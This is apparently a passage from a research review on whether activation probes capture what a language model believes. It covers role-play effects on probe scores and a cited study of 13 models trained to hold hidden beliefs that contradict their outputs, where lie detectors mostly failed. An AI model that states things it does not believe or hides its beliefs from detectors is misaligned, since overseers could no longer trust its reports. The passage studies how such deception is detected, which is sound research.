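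Role-play lowered the probe's scores for falsehoods, but less for those the character would have believed. This held for all 15 characters, whether the researchers used prompts or fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on in-character examples. The scores for the character's false beliefs still didn't move far toward truth. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, these beliefs averaged 0.43 after fine-tuning, 0.05 higher than before.

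By subtraction, the old beliefs must have started at about 0.38, well above the average falsehood. The probe may respond partly to how widely people have asserted a claim, but the old beliefs may just sound more scientific. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might track coherence or likelihood. Since modern texts mostly reject these beliefs, a probe for present-day common belief would reject them too.

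Testing whether a probe has found a model's belief requires knowing what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still performed well, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

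### Testing a probe on misconceptions

A limited search found no study that trains a probe on uncontroversial statements and then compares its classifications of present-day misconceptions with both the truth and common belief. Namjoo and colleagues came close with their TruthfulQA classifiers, but they trained them on the benchmark itself, and the classifiers partly learned the style of its answers.

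Such a test would score a probe of the model's activations against the two answer keys, using myths, surprising truths and the negations of both, all written in a similar style. If the model repeated a myth but the probe classified it as false, the activations would contain information missing from the output. That information could still come from training texts that debunk the myth.

A failed test would be harder to interpret. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a truth probe can fail even when another simple probe could recover the truth from the same activations. If a probe classified the myths as true, researchers would have to train a new one on statements where truth and common belief differ before concluding that the model doesn't distinguish them.
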